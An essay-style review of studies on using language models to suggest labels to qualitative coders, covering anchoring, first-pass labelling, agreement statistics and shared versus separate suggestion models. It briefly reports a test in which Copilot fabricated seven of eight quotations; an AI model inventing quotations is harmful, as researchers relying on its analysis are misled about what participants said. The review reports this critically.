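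De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, replies that researchers should test whether a person working with a model can produce an analysis comparable to a human analyst's. Jowsey and others had run such a test with Microsoft's Copilot. On one dataset, Copilot found no themes for the practitioners, who made up 21 of the 33 participants, and it fabricated seven of its eight quotations. De Paoli objects that the researchers put the whole dataset and all six phases of the analysis into one prompt and made little attempt to refine it.

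De Paoli may well be right about the test, but a better result wouldn't answer the main objection. Even if a model's analysis were as good as Ines's, it would not be written from her perspective. The objection is therefore strong for reflexive work, but much weaker for a team that only wants many candidate codes. Such a team could reasonably use a model once the coders have written their own codes. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the concerns about meaning-making but thinks they don't justify a complete ban, and distinguishes AI-led from human-led analysis.

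The way researchers prefer to use AI may not be the way that best protects their perspective. In *Not a Collaborator or a Supervisor, but an Assistant*, Puranik, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 qualitative researchers, who generally preferred to code without AI. They were open to suggestions they could accept or reject, but many disliked having an AI review codes they had already made, because it undermined their sense of ownership. Yet when the AI reviews codes afterwards, the researcher has at least recorded her own reading before the AI can influence it.

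### Routine work with a settled codebook

After a team has agreed on its categories, it may still have hundreds of interviews to code. If the codebook now lists precautions against the software failing under distrust, the four "trust" labels look like mistakes or signs that the rule is hard to apply, and the team has little reason to preserve them in either case.

Nakamura and colleagues provide the best evidence that models can take over much of this work. They took a yes-or-no coding task from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. Three doctoral students, who were also the researchers, and 13 language models coded the texts using the same codebooks. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and all but one of the models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven, the students' alpha averaged 0.28, and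 the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

The models also tended to disagree with each other about the same texts that divided the people. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement among the models from 0 to 0.5, where 0.5 is an even split. In the more reliable studies, it averaged 0.075 when the three people were unanimous and 0.250 when they were divided. For one task, the researchers then wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the people, although two weaker models did worse. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much disagreement comes from unclear texts and rules, and that there is "little empirical basis for preferring attentive human coding" on quality alone.

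The paper acknowledges that its human benchmark was fairly low because the coders had no training or practice round. The three coders also shared a profession, so the study couldn't reveal a reading that all three and the models had missed. The comparison depended on separate judgements, so the coders didn't discuss difficult texts. Discussion would have given them shared interpretations that weren't in the codebook.

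A higher alpha doesn't prove that a new rule is good, either. Aroyo and Welty found that more detailed guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality, which they call "perfuming the agreement scores". One 2002 set of guidelines told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change. Given a sentence saying Monica Lewinsky had come somewhere to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital, they had to record that she was located in the capital. Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing unclear texts into one category can raise agreement while making the measure less valid.

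They propose reporting a range instead. Suppose 300 of 1,000 interview answers clearly express distrust, 600 clearly don't, and 100 are unclear. The share expressing distrust is then between 30% and 40%, depending on how one counts the unclear answers.

Some codebooks have categories whose boundaries remain unclear however carefully annotators read. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 students label sentences from TED talks as expressing emotion, judging people's behaviour, or appreciating things. Praise for a performance is often also praise for the performer, and the trained students did not reach high agreement. Language models did best when the researchers compared their labels with those of one experienced linguist. This makes a model useful to a team that has chosen to follow that linguist's reading, but it doesn't show that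 the students' readings were wrong.

In routine coding, then, shared suggestions threaten the team's ability to notice a bad rule more than the accuracy of individual labels. If all ten coders accept "distrust", nobody will ask whether a ward that requires paper lists should be an exception. Nakamura and colleagues advise coding a small random sample by hand first, whether people or a tool will label the rest.

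### Error or perspective?

These positions overlap. Plank counts slips of attention as errors, and Aroyo and Welty discount workers who consistently disagree with everybody else. Nakamura and colleagues accept that some texts will stay ambiguous under any codebook. They disagree about whether the four coders who chose "trust" were mistaken. If a suggestion or a new rule turns the six-to-four vote into ten to nil, agreement rises by the same amount whether the team has removed four mistakes or four legitimate readings.

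Plank says that separating errors from meaningful variation remains an open problem. Asking annotators for their reasons helps, and Plank describes annotation projects that collected written rationales and flags for uncertainty. If Tom explains that he missed the sentence about the paper list, his label was an error. If he says that careful nurses keep a paper list whatever they think of the software, he has a different idea of what the list means. The team can also give him the same remark a month later. A slip probably won't recur, but a settled view or a misunderstanding of the codebook probably will.

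Aroyo and Welty identify poor workers partly by how far their labels depart from everyone else's, which makes sense when people work separately. But if nine coders accept the model's suggested label and another, Ines, keeps rejecting it, the same measure could mark her as unreliable.

A team that is unsure whether the variation in its labels reflects differences in perspective should probably assume at first that it does, because the team can merge separate labels later but can't recover ten separate judgements from ten accepted AI suggestions. It also doesn't need every kind of independence for every purpose.

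| Purpose | What convergence can damage | Independence needed most |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a right answer | The chance that one coder catches another's mistake | Conditional independence |
| Recording how people differ | The proportions, and the minority's answers | Separate perspective, with no common influence before the label is recorded |
| Open coding | Readings that nobody expected | Separate perspective, including from the model |
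| Applying a settled codebook | Warnings that a rule is unclear or wrong | No communication, and no common influence beyond the codebook and documented training, on a test sample |

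## Whether and when to show coders AI suggestions

Most teams can show coders AI suggestions on only some of the items, or only after the coders have answered. How much either measure helps depends on how suggestions influence coders who haven't yet decided.

### Checking a label instead of choosing one

If the tool has already proposed "trust" for the nurse's remark about the paper list, Ines can just decide whether "trust" is acceptable, which is easier than choosing among the codes. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a different decision process, in which the coder first decides whether the suggested label is correct and considers the others only if it isn't. The nurse did say that the software works fine, so "trust" is defensible, and Ines may accept it without comparing it with "distrust",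 which she would have chosen on her own.

Seeing an AI suggestion first can anchor a coder, pulling her judgement toward it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated anchoring in 1974 with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. The median estimate of African countries' share of the United Nations was 25% among people who saw it stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Unlike the wheel's number, an AI suggestion usually carries some information, so a coder who moves toward it isn't necessarily making a mistake. But anchoring can pull her toward a bad suggestion as well as a good one.

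Coders can also save effort by accepting the suggestion, because accepting it takes one click and rejecting it often means finding something better. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 crowdworkers who checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a value that "the AI" had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written the values themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong value as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

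The people who had to type flagged fewer values. They let more wrong values through but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for who the participants were. So the extra work made people less willing to object without making the labels worse overall. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Beck, Eckman and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that nobody saves work by accepting a suggestion.

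Participants' trust in AI affected their performance more than money did. A week before the task, 1,230 of them answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those who viewed it favourably missed more errors. Sceptics were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct values. Participants seem to have formed this trust before the task, because it made no clear difference whether the first three values they saw were all right or all wrong. A team of AI enthusiasts may therefore miss the same errors, which is a reason to recruit coders with mixed attitudes.

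Explaining each suggestion may not help coders judge which ones to trust. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on a model mostly when its prediction was wrong, and people's accuracy did not meaningfully change.

How often people catch a mistake also depends very much on the kind of mistake. In the emissions study, people caught 82% of the values with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the mistakes that couldn't be seen without understanding the task's definitions. If five coders each caught 77% of a model's mistakes independently, a majority would catch 92% of them. If each caught 31%, a majority would catch only 18%, fewer than one coder working alone.

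Wrong suggestions for interview answers usually come from misapplied definitions, so the lower figure is probably closer to what a research team should expect. That figure is only a rough guide because just four of the seven tables that counted toward the results contained errors. The study also had no group without suggestions, and people who didn't understand the definitions would have made some of these mistakes anyway.

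### One model's suggestions, shown in three ways

To measure how much suggestions change the labels, a team needs a control group of coders who label the same items without suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, by Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara, included one. The researchers used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccination. Community workers had written a codebook of 20 labels for these conversations, such as "Family & Friends" for speakers whose relatives influenced their health decisions. Five crowdworkers labelled each quote and could apply as many labels as they liked. A label counted if at least three of them chose it.

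The control group saw only the quote and the codebook. A second group also saw the line "Suggested tags:" followed by the labels that OpenAI's GPT-4 had chosen. A third group saw the same line with the words "from AI" added. For the last group, the interface had already highlighted GPT-4's labels among the answer options. Each coder worked in only one group.

Schroeder and colleagues then calculated what share of GPT-4's suggested labels the coders had also applied:

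| Coders who had to agree | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three presentations, so seeing a suggestion at all mattered much more than how it looked. Highlighting did affect unanimity, producing the 38%. Coders found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they knew an AI had made them. Suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, had a smaller effect, with 65% of them winning a majority.

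Schroeder and colleagues also describe the rise from 8% to 38% as a rise in full agreement among coders, but their formula counts only labels that GPT-4 suggested. If five coders agreed on a label that GPT-4 had missed, the percentage would not change.

The new labels made GPT-4 look far better. The researchers scored it with F1, a common measure that combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the model's labels that also appear in the standard, meaning the set of labels treated as correct. Recall is the share of the standard's labels that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

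F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model labels 10 interview answers "distrust" and the standard contains 8 such answers, 6 of which the model found. Precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. If the coders then see the model's labels and adopt three more of them, the standard grows to 11 answers, 9 of which match the model's. F1 rises to 0.86, although the model's labels are the same as before.

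GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of coders who had seen its suggestions as text. For "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships", a label about community organisations, the scores were 0.28 and 0.82. If a team reported the 0.79 as evidence that GPT-4 can code like a person, that score would partly reflect how often coders had copied GPT-4's suggestions.

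AI suggestions can also change the substance of an analysis. In the control group's labels, "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of the reasons speakers gave for their own vaccine decisions, with 4 occurrences in the 200 quotes. With text suggestions, it had 19 and tied for second most common. A health department could draw opposite conclusions from the two sets of labels about whether to publish more data.

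GPT-4's suggestions may have misled the coders or reminded them of labels they had overlooked, which is easy to do with 20 labels and quotes averaging almost 600 characters. The control group's majority may also have been wrong, since crowdworkers had shown only low to medium agreement in an earlier trial. The experiment can't separate reminders from errors, but in either case the F1 of 0.79 is not a fair test of GPT-4. Someone who knew the codebook well could learn a lot by rereading the extra "data" quotes.

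Suggestions didn't save time. Coders averaged 54 seconds per quote without them and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's. Some of the increase may come from an extra question asking the assisted groups to rate the suggestions. Those groups also reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident. They did no better on the test questions, but these were easy questions that nearly everyone had agreed on in the trial.

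The preprint reports 410 coders, while the conference abstract reports 350. The design required 350. There were seven groups, including one with Llama's suggestions and two that labelled conversations from Boston, and each group needed 50 people to label 200 quotes five times at 20 quotes per person. The other 60 may include the 35 people in the trial and replacements for coders who did not finish. Both versions report about 7,000 annotations, so the discrepancy hardly affects the results.

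### Expertise and practice

Crowdworkers might be unusually easy to influence. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) instead studied four policy experts who were analysing interviews about AI policy in India. The experts assigned topics to each paragraph from a list of 20 they had agreed on. Each expert coded one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's assignments already highlighted. The transcripts were rotated so that different experts coded each one with and without GPT-4's assignments.

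The experts' average agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. Agreement rose for all four experts, but only from 0.60 to 0.62 for one, compared with 0.29 to 0.84 for another. The very small p-value that Choi and colleagues report overstates the evidence, because it treats the 176 paragraphs per condition as independent when only four people coded them. Still, the result is clear enough to show that professional knowledge does not protect coders from anchoring.

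The earlier stage, in which the experts drew up their topic list, was a small test of AI suggestions in open coding. Two of them worked without help and ended with a combined list of 27 topics. The other two began with GPT-4's list of 22 and ended with 12, mostly by merging and deleting its topics. All four then negotiated a final list, which included five topics that GPT-4 had missed entirely, such as "Policing & Surveillance", which the experts defended strongly. If everyone had started from GPT-4's list, the team might never have discussed policing.

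*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (Schulz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) found a much smaller effect. Coders marked reasoning steps, such as forming a hypothesis or weighing evidence, in German texts by students of medicine and teaching. Five experts coded the medical texts and four coded the teaching texts, and two in each group never received suggestions.

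Before the suggestions began, the assisted and unassisted experts agreed with the model about equally. Afterwards, the assisted experts' agreement with it was higher by roughly 0.1 on a version of Krippendorff's alpha. Schulz and colleagues make a good argument that this bias is negligible. In the teaching texts, an assisted and an unassisted coder agreed with each other almost as well (0.68) as two unassisted coders did (0.69). If the suggestions had pulled the assisted coders far from their own judgement, the first figure should have been clearly lower. The medical results are harder to interpret because one unassisted coder's labels differed sharply from everyone else's in one phase. A gap of 0.1 would also matter to anyone using the labels to evaluate the model.

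Practice is one likely reason the effect was so much smaller than in Choi and colleagues' study. Every expert in the German study had already coded 250 texts without suggestions, so they had formed their own habits before the model could influence them, whereas Choi and colleagues' experts were using a new topic list. The German researchers also told the experts to accept a suggestion only if they would have made the same annotation unaided, and the experts accepted just over half. If practice is the explanation, a team could protect its coders by letting them work alone until they know the codebook well, but neither study tested this directly.

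Suggestions can also make labels more accurate. Beck, Lee and colleagues asked 21 social science students to sort German tweets by whether they supported, opposed, merely mentioned or were unrelated to measures against Covid-19. On tweets that experts had already labelled, the seven students without suggestions were right 71% of the time, while seven who saw suggestions from a fixed model were right 91% of the time. The students with suggestions also agreed with each other more, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.48 on a version of kappa for more than two coders.

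The size of this gain is misleading, however, because the test tweets came from the same 200 that the researchers had used to build the model. The model's suggestions matched the experts' labels 97% of the time on those tweets, but only 68% of the time on expert-labelled tweets held back from training. The students would probably have gained much less from suggestions of that lower quality. They did reject more than a quarter of the suggestions overall, and often corrected an obvious type of mistake, in which the model treated any tweet containing a word like "measures" as a comment on government policy, including one about Naomi Campbell wearing a protective suit on a trip.

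### A consensus that includes the assisted coders

*An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a model's suggestions made coders more consistent without distorting their judgement at all, a stronger claim than Schulz and colleagues made. Eighteen volunteers divided videos, many from surveillance cameras, into segments and marked each segment as normal or abnormal. Each volunteer coded five videos from scratch and five with segments proposed by a model. Six people coded each of the 30 videos, three with suggestions and three without.

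Gutiérrez and colleagues measured similarity with adjusted mutual information, which is 1 if two people divide a video identically and about 0 if they match only by chance. Agreement among coders was 0.62 without suggestions and 0.67 with them. To check whether the suggestions distorted the labels, they combined all six coders' labels for each video into a consensus and compared each coder with it. The assisted coders scored 0.64 and the unassisted coders 0.63. They argue that the assisted score would have dropped if coders had been accepting bad suggestions.

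It might not have dropped, because half of the people who formed the consensus had seen the suggestions. Suppose there are 100 clips, and the three unassisted coders label all of them identically. The model suggests a different label for 20 clips, and the three assisted coders accept every suggestion. All six then agree on 80 clips and split three against three on the rest. If a coin toss settles each tie, both groups match the consensus on 90 clips on average, even though the model changed a fifth of the assisted labels.

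This happens because the consensus gives both groups equal weight. Any two groups with the same level of internal agreement will score about the same, however much they differ from each other. The near-equal scores could therefore occur with no distortion or with a lot of it.

A better test would compare the assisted coders with a consensus of unassisted coders only. The consensus used to score an unassisted coder would have to exclude that coder, leaving just two people per video, so a separate reference group would be better still. A simpler alternative is to compare pairs of coders from different groups with pairs of unassisted coders, as Schulz and colleagues did. Other researchers could run that check on the data Gutiérrez and colleagues have released.

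Seeing suggestions may have pulled coders toward the model's segments in the study by Gutiérrez and colleagues. They used an image model from the same family as the one behind the suggestions to measure how neatly each person's segments separated the footage. The average score rose from 0.28 without suggestions to 0.41 with them. They interpret this as a reduction in random variation, which may be partly right, but coders who simply copied the model's segments would also have scored higher.

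### Suggestions on request, already filled in, or delayed

A team has four main ways to arrange the work:

| Arrangement | What the coder starts from | What the team learns about her own judgement | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | The item and the codebook | Her label | No help with things she overlooks |
| Suggestions on request | The item, until she asks | Her label on items where she didn't ask | The model's influence is greatest on hard items |
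| Pre-filled labels | The model's answer | Only whether she changed it | She can accept without reading |
| First pass, then reveal | The item, then her own answer beside the model's | Her label before and after | Full coding time plus a second look |

Pre-filled labels are the hardest to justify if a team plans to use agreement as evidence. If Ines leaves a pre-filled "trust" unchanged, the record is the same whether she thought about the paper list or went straight to the next answer. Pre-filled labels make more sense when the model is known to be accurate and the team only wants correct labels.

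Showing suggestions only on request seems a reasonable compromise, since coders can try each item first, but none of the annotation experiments described here tested it. Its weakness is that coders will mostly ask for help with difficult items, where they are already likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each coder adopts a suggestion on one answer in ten, and the model is as accurate as the coders. If those answers were spread evenly, the error correlation would be 0.01, by the earlier calculation. If they all fall in the hardest fifth of the answers, each coder adopts suggestions on half of the answers there, and the correlation on that fifth is 0.25. A team that uses this arrangement should at least record every request, and should not count a label given after a request as a separate judgement.

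### Recording a first pass

A first pass is the set of labels a coder records before seeing any suggestion or any other coder's work. Suppose a coder, Ines, reads a nurse's remark and labels it "distrust". The tool locks that label before showing her the model's suggestion, "trust". She can then keep her label or change it, and the tool stores both her first and final labels.

Psychologists have long used this sequence to study how people take advice. In an experiment on financial decisions reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants made a choice and rated their confidence. They then saw either an AI's advice or a message that none was available, and returned to the same question with their first choice already filled in. It would be worth having annotation software fill in the coder's first label in the same way, so that keeping it takes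 no effort.

The evidence supports having coders make their own judgement before they see an AI suggestion, though it has gaps. Agudo and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge legal cases from testimonies. When the AI's assessment was wrong, people who judged before seeing it were more accurate than people who judged afterwards, in both experiments. When the AI was right, seeing its assessment first seemed to help in the first experiment, but the advantage was not statistically significant in the second, which was larger and used a more sensitive scale. For the people who judged first, these comparisons use the judgement they made before seeing the AI's assessment, so the assessment couldn't have affected it. The results therefore show that seeing a wrong assessment first makes judgements less accurate, but not that people who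 have committed to an answer will resist bad advice they see later.

A randomized experiment with trainee teachers bears more directly on that question. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* compared participants who responded to a teaching scenario before seeing an AI's recommendation with participants who saw the recommendation first. Those who responded first were less susceptible to misleading advice. The researchers suggest that people who have already worked out a plan and their reasons for it can compare the advice with their own thinking. A possible disadvantage, they add, is that people may become committed to their first answer and reject good advice. They did not measure either mechanism.

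Stubbornness of that kind would make the final labels somewhat less accurate, but it would not affect the first pass. A team can calculate agreement from the first pass and use the revised labels for its analysis. It can also combine the first-pass labels with the model's by a fixed rule, without showing coders the suggestions. In the earlier example with a 90% accurate model, a rule of this kind was right 92.5% of the time.

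Having both labels also lets the team find out whether a coder is checking suggestions or just following them. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made 50 predictions with AI advice. Several of the study's measures depend on a recorded first answer, including how often people switched to the AI's answer and how often they kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

Suppose Ines's first pass differs from the model's labels on 60 answers, and a review finds that the model was right on 35 of them and Ines on 25. After seeing the model's labels, she switches to them on 30 answers. If the model was right on 25 of those 30, she adopted 71% of the good suggestions and 20% of the bad ones, for a net gain of 20 correct labels. If it was right on only 18, she adopted about half of each. In Goldman's terms, she would then be a non-discriminating reflector on the disputed answers, even though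 she rejected 30 suggestions. If the labels had been pre-filled, we couldn't tell these two cases apart, because there would be no record of her initial judgements.

If Ines sees the model's label after every answer, she will learn which labels it tends to give, and her first pass on the fiftieth answer may no longer be fully independent. Schulz and colleagues found a sign of this in the medical texts, where the assisted coders continued to agree with the model somewhat more than the control group did, even in phases without suggestions. In the teaching texts, the effect faded. Finishing a whole batch before seeing any of the model's labels is therefore safer, but coders will then have to reread answers they have half forgotten.

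Some projects show the model's labels only to a reviewer. In *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from the language-learning company Duolingo, one trained coder per language labelled short texts for clues about the speaker, such as age or diet. The coders worked before anyone considered the model's answers, because the researchers knew of the anchoring that Choi and Schroeder had reported. A senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where coder and model disagreed, and kept the coder's label unless there was clear evidence against it. This requires much less rereading than a full reveal, but only a random audit can catch mistakes that the coder and model share. The project also used random audits.

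### What a first pass costs in time

One objection to having coders first label without suggestions is that it loses the time the suggestions were meant to save. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) decided against unassisted labelling for this reason in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*. Two annotators judged which emotions short Polish texts might evoke, first by correcting a model's labels and then without seeing them. Working without the labels took about 50% longer and slightly lowered agreement, so the annotators went back to correcting the model's labels for the next 160 texts. The time saved is a fair reason for that choice, but the drop in agreement is a poor one, because correcting the same model's labels may have raised the annotators' agreement in the first place.

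Other studies give very different figures. In the video study, coders averaged 190 seconds per video without suggestions and 146 with them, so unassisted work took 30% longer. Three of Choi and colleagues' experts (the fourth was interrupted) read at 96 words a minute alone and 225 with suggestions. *AIANO* (2026) reports that 15 people took a median of 6 minutes to do a task with an AI-assisted tool and 10 with a standard one, although the tools may have differed in other ways. But the crowdworkers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment were faster without suggestions. The time saved seems to depend on the task and on how carefully people check the suggestions. The largest saving came in a study where coders also moved strongly toward the model's suggestions.

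University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, which discusses how people should grade the output of language models, accepts that grading first removes anchoring but raises an objection about quality. It argues that the grader then has no support in a difficult task, and that people interpret instructions differently, miss relevant information and change their criteria as they go. It recommends instead that experts decide what information matters and a model searches for it in large amounts of text. For the hospital interviews, the coders could decide that keeping a private backup counts as distrust, and the model could then find every mention of one. The coders would control what the code means, but they would still depend on the model to find the relevant passages, so somebody would need to read a sample of the interviews in full.

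Having coders label a sample before they see any suggestions is also the quickest way to keep some separate judgements. Suppose five coders each label the same 1,000 interview answers, and each answer takes 40 seconds with suggestions and 60 without, as Langner and colleagues' ratio would imply. Using suggestions throughout takes about 56 hours of work in total. If the coders first label every answer without suggestions, then spend 20 seconds reviewing each of the 30% on which they disagree with the model, the total is about 92 hours. If they do this for only 200 randomly chosen answers, before they have seen any suggestions, and use suggestions for the other 800, the total is about 63 hours. This takes 13% more time than using suggestions throughout, and the team can use the 200 answers to measure agreement between people who have not yet seen the model's labels.

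## One shared model or a separate model for each coder

In most of the experiments so far, the model stayed the same while people worked. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, for example, the suggestions came from GPT-4 or Llama, and neither model learned from how the coders used them. Other tools keep learning from coders' labels. A team that uses one has to decide whether its coders all train one shared model or each train their own, because a shared model can carry one coder's ideas to another.

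### How one coder's wording reaches another

CoAIcoder, a program Gao and colleagues built for pairs of coders, works like a shared document with comments in the margin. Suppose Tom and Ruth are using it to open-code the hospital interviews. Tom highlights the nurse's remark about her paper list, types "backup habits" and clicks "save".

The program stores the remark and the code together. It collects everything the two coders have saved, groups the passages by code, and trains a new classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, one for each code. Training takes about six seconds, and replacing the old model takes about four more. When both coders are working, the program does this three to six times a minute.

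Later, Ruth highlights another nurse's answer: "I print the rota every Friday, just in case." If she asks for suggestions, she gets up to five codes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. "Backup habits" may come first with a score of 0.9, because the answer resembles the one Tom coded. If Ruth selects it, her passage becomes another example of Tom's code, and the next version of the model will probably suggest that code more readily.

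The score is easy to misread because it reflects how well a passage fits a code that somebody has already used. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the code is a good interpretation. If only Tom has coded answers like the one Ruth is reading, a high score mostly means that Tom would call it "backup habits". Ruth doesn't know this, because the list doesn't show who invented each code.

With separate models, the program goes through the same steps using only one coder's history. Ruth's list contains only codes she has typed herself, so the program can't pass "backup habits" from Tom to her. Her model can still reinforce her own mistakes. If she misreads an early answer, it may suggest the same wrong code for similar answers later. This would make her own coding more consistent, but it wouldn't make her agree with Tom.

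### An experiment with 32 pairs

To test the effect of sharing a model, Gao and colleagues recruited 64 people in Singapore who had never done qualitative analysis. After about 15 minutes of training, they worked in pairs on transcripts of mock job interviews, with eight pairs randomly assigned to each of four conditions. In one condition, coders had no AI, and in another, each coder had a separate model. Pairs in the other two conditions shared a model. In one of these, the second coder started after the first had finished, so the model already had the first coder's codes. In the other, both coders worked at the same time.

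Each pair went through three phases. The coders first spent up to 20 minutes open-coding two transcripts of about 1,000 words each. They then met for up to 40 minutes to agree on a codebook. Finally, each coder had up to 10 minutes to apply the codebook to a third transcript, and the coders who had AI suggestions kept them for this phase too.

The main measure of variety was code diversity, the number of distinct codes a pair produced. Two of the researchers merged each pair's codes that had similar meanings. For example, they made "Introduction of Leadership Experience" and "Application of Leadership" subcodes of a single code, "Leadership".

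The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the four conditions. The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if the conditions had no effect.

| Measure | Lowest average | Highest average | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open coding: minutes | 16.1 (shared, in turn) | 19.0 (no AI) | 0.028 |
| Open coding: Cohen's kappa | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.049 |
| Open coding: distinct codes | 9.88 (shared, in turn) | 14.88 (no AI) | 0.046 |
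| Open coding: subcodes | 17.25 (shared, in turn) | 30.25 (no AI) | 0.085 |
| After discussion: distinct codes | 6.00 (no AI) | 8.00 (shared, in turn) | 0.64 |
| Third transcript: Cohen's kappa | 0.51 (no AI) | 0.65 (separate models) | 0.63 |
| All phases: minutes | 46.6 (shared, live) | 57.3 (no AI) | 0.082 |

Pairs who took turns using a shared model produced a third fewer distinct codes than pairs without AI, and pairs who used one at the same time produced about 10.5 distinct codes. Agreement in the first phase was highest with shared models but low in every group, as one would expect from beginners inventing their own codes.

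Using separate models didn't differ significantly from using no AI, nor did working live from working in turn. The differences in the number of codes disappeared after the discussion. Agreement on the third transcript didn't differ significantly either, but that comparison is weak evidence about independence because the pairs with a shared model were still receiving its suggestions.

### How much eight pairs per condition can show

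The drop from 14.88 codes to 9.88 should reflect a difference in ideas, because the researchers had already merged different wordings of the same idea. But the difference depends on how the two researchers merged the codes, and the paper doesn't mention hiding from them which condition each pair had worked in.

The statistical evidence is fairly weak. Gao and colleagues used a test that matches every pair in one condition with every pair in another, for 64 match-ups. In 54 of these, counting a tie as half, the pair without AI had more codes than the pair sharing a model in turn. That gives a p-value of 0.023. But four conditions allow six such comparisons, and a standard correction for that would require a p-value below about 0.008. The paper also reports about a dozen overall tests on different measures. If the conditions had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 46%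 chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The paper mentions no correction for multiple tests.

The evidence is weakest for the comparison that matters most to a team choosing between shared and separate models. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of codes between these two arrangements; the only significant difference was between no AI and a shared model used in turn. However, shared models used in turn made open coding faster than separate models did (p = 0.044), and shared models used live produced higher agreement (p = 0.049).

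The researchers also replaced four pairs whose work did not meet their standards. Some grounds for replacement, such as coding less than 85% of the material, were unrelated to the suggestions. Another was extremely low code diversity, which is a problem because diversity was one of the outcomes. If a shared model led a pair to label everything "Experience", replacing that pair would hide the effect the study was meant to detect. The researchers don't report which conditions the four pairs came from.

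Even so, the result is believable. With both kinds of shared model, speed, agreement and diversity changed as one would expect if coders were reusing each other's codes. The result also fits what happened with the policy experts mentioned earlier, who ended with less than half as many topics when they started from GPT-4's list. The size of the effect on another team is much less certain. The coders were beginners, and the researchers had encouraged them to produce many different codes, which might have made the loss of diversity smaller or larger than in ordinary work.

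### Working live or in turn

Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between coders who shared a model live and coders who shared it in turn. Eight pairs per condition are too few to establish that timing doesn't matter.

Suppose the number of codes has a standard deviation of four across pairs, which is roughly what the results above imply. If the true difference between the two ways of sharing were two codes, a standard test on two groups of eight pairs would detect it only about 15% of the time. The difference would have to be about six codes for an 80% chance of detection, which is more than the whole gap between no AI and a shared model. Detecting a difference of two codes with the same reliability would take about 64 pairs per condition.

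The interviews suggest that timing affected how coders worked. Some second coders tended to choose from the list instead of proposing their own codes, perhaps because the model had already learned so much from the first coder. One said they could be "subconsciously" influenced by a suggestion with a high confidence score.

When coders worked live, differences in their speed caused a problem. A slower coder kept finding that the model already offered, with a score of 0.9, "the code I would have written". This coder felt biased, though both coders may have thought of the same code independently and the faster one entered it first. The saved labels would look the same if the slower coder had copied the faster one, so the team can't count them as two separate judgements.

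Coding in turn and coding live also leave a team with different data. When coders work in turn, the first sees only his own codes, so his labels are as independent of his partner's as they would be with a separate model. When they work live, each can influence the other from the first few minutes. A team that insists on a shared model can therefore keep one uninfluenced set of labels by having its coders work in turn, and it should think about who goes first. If Ines, the former nurse, codes after four colleagues, the model will show her their readings of the paper list before she has recorded her own.

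### Does discussion make up for the lost codes?

During the discussion, pairs without AI went from 14.88 codes to 6.00, while pairs who took turns using a shared model went from 9.88 to 8.00. Arguably, nothing was lost by sharing the model, since the pairs without AI discarded or merged most of their extra codes anyway.

The number of codes in the final codebook doesn't show how good they are, though. A pair that has fifteen codes to choose from may end up with a better six than a pair that has ten. Suppose each code has some usefulness between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely, and the pair always keeps the best six. The average usefulness of the best six out of N codes is then

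100 × [1 − 7 / (2(N + 1))]

which is 78 for fifteen codes and 68 for ten. Real coders combine codes as well as choosing among them, and they don't choose perfectly, so the true gain would probably be smaller.

An experiment on product design suggests that a team can benefit from a large collection of ideas even if it discards most of them. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 148 three-person teams access to the same language model on different schedules. Teams that had it while they were collecting ideas reached the selection stage with about 20 distinct ideas instead of about 4. They cut these to fewer than three proposals, which experts rated higher than those of teams without AI. Other teams also had the model for 15 minutes, but only after they were supposed to start selecting, and their proposals were rated no better than those of teams without AI.

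However, the AI's effect was in a different direction. The language model added ideas, whereas CoAIcoder could only share codes that one of the coders had already typed.

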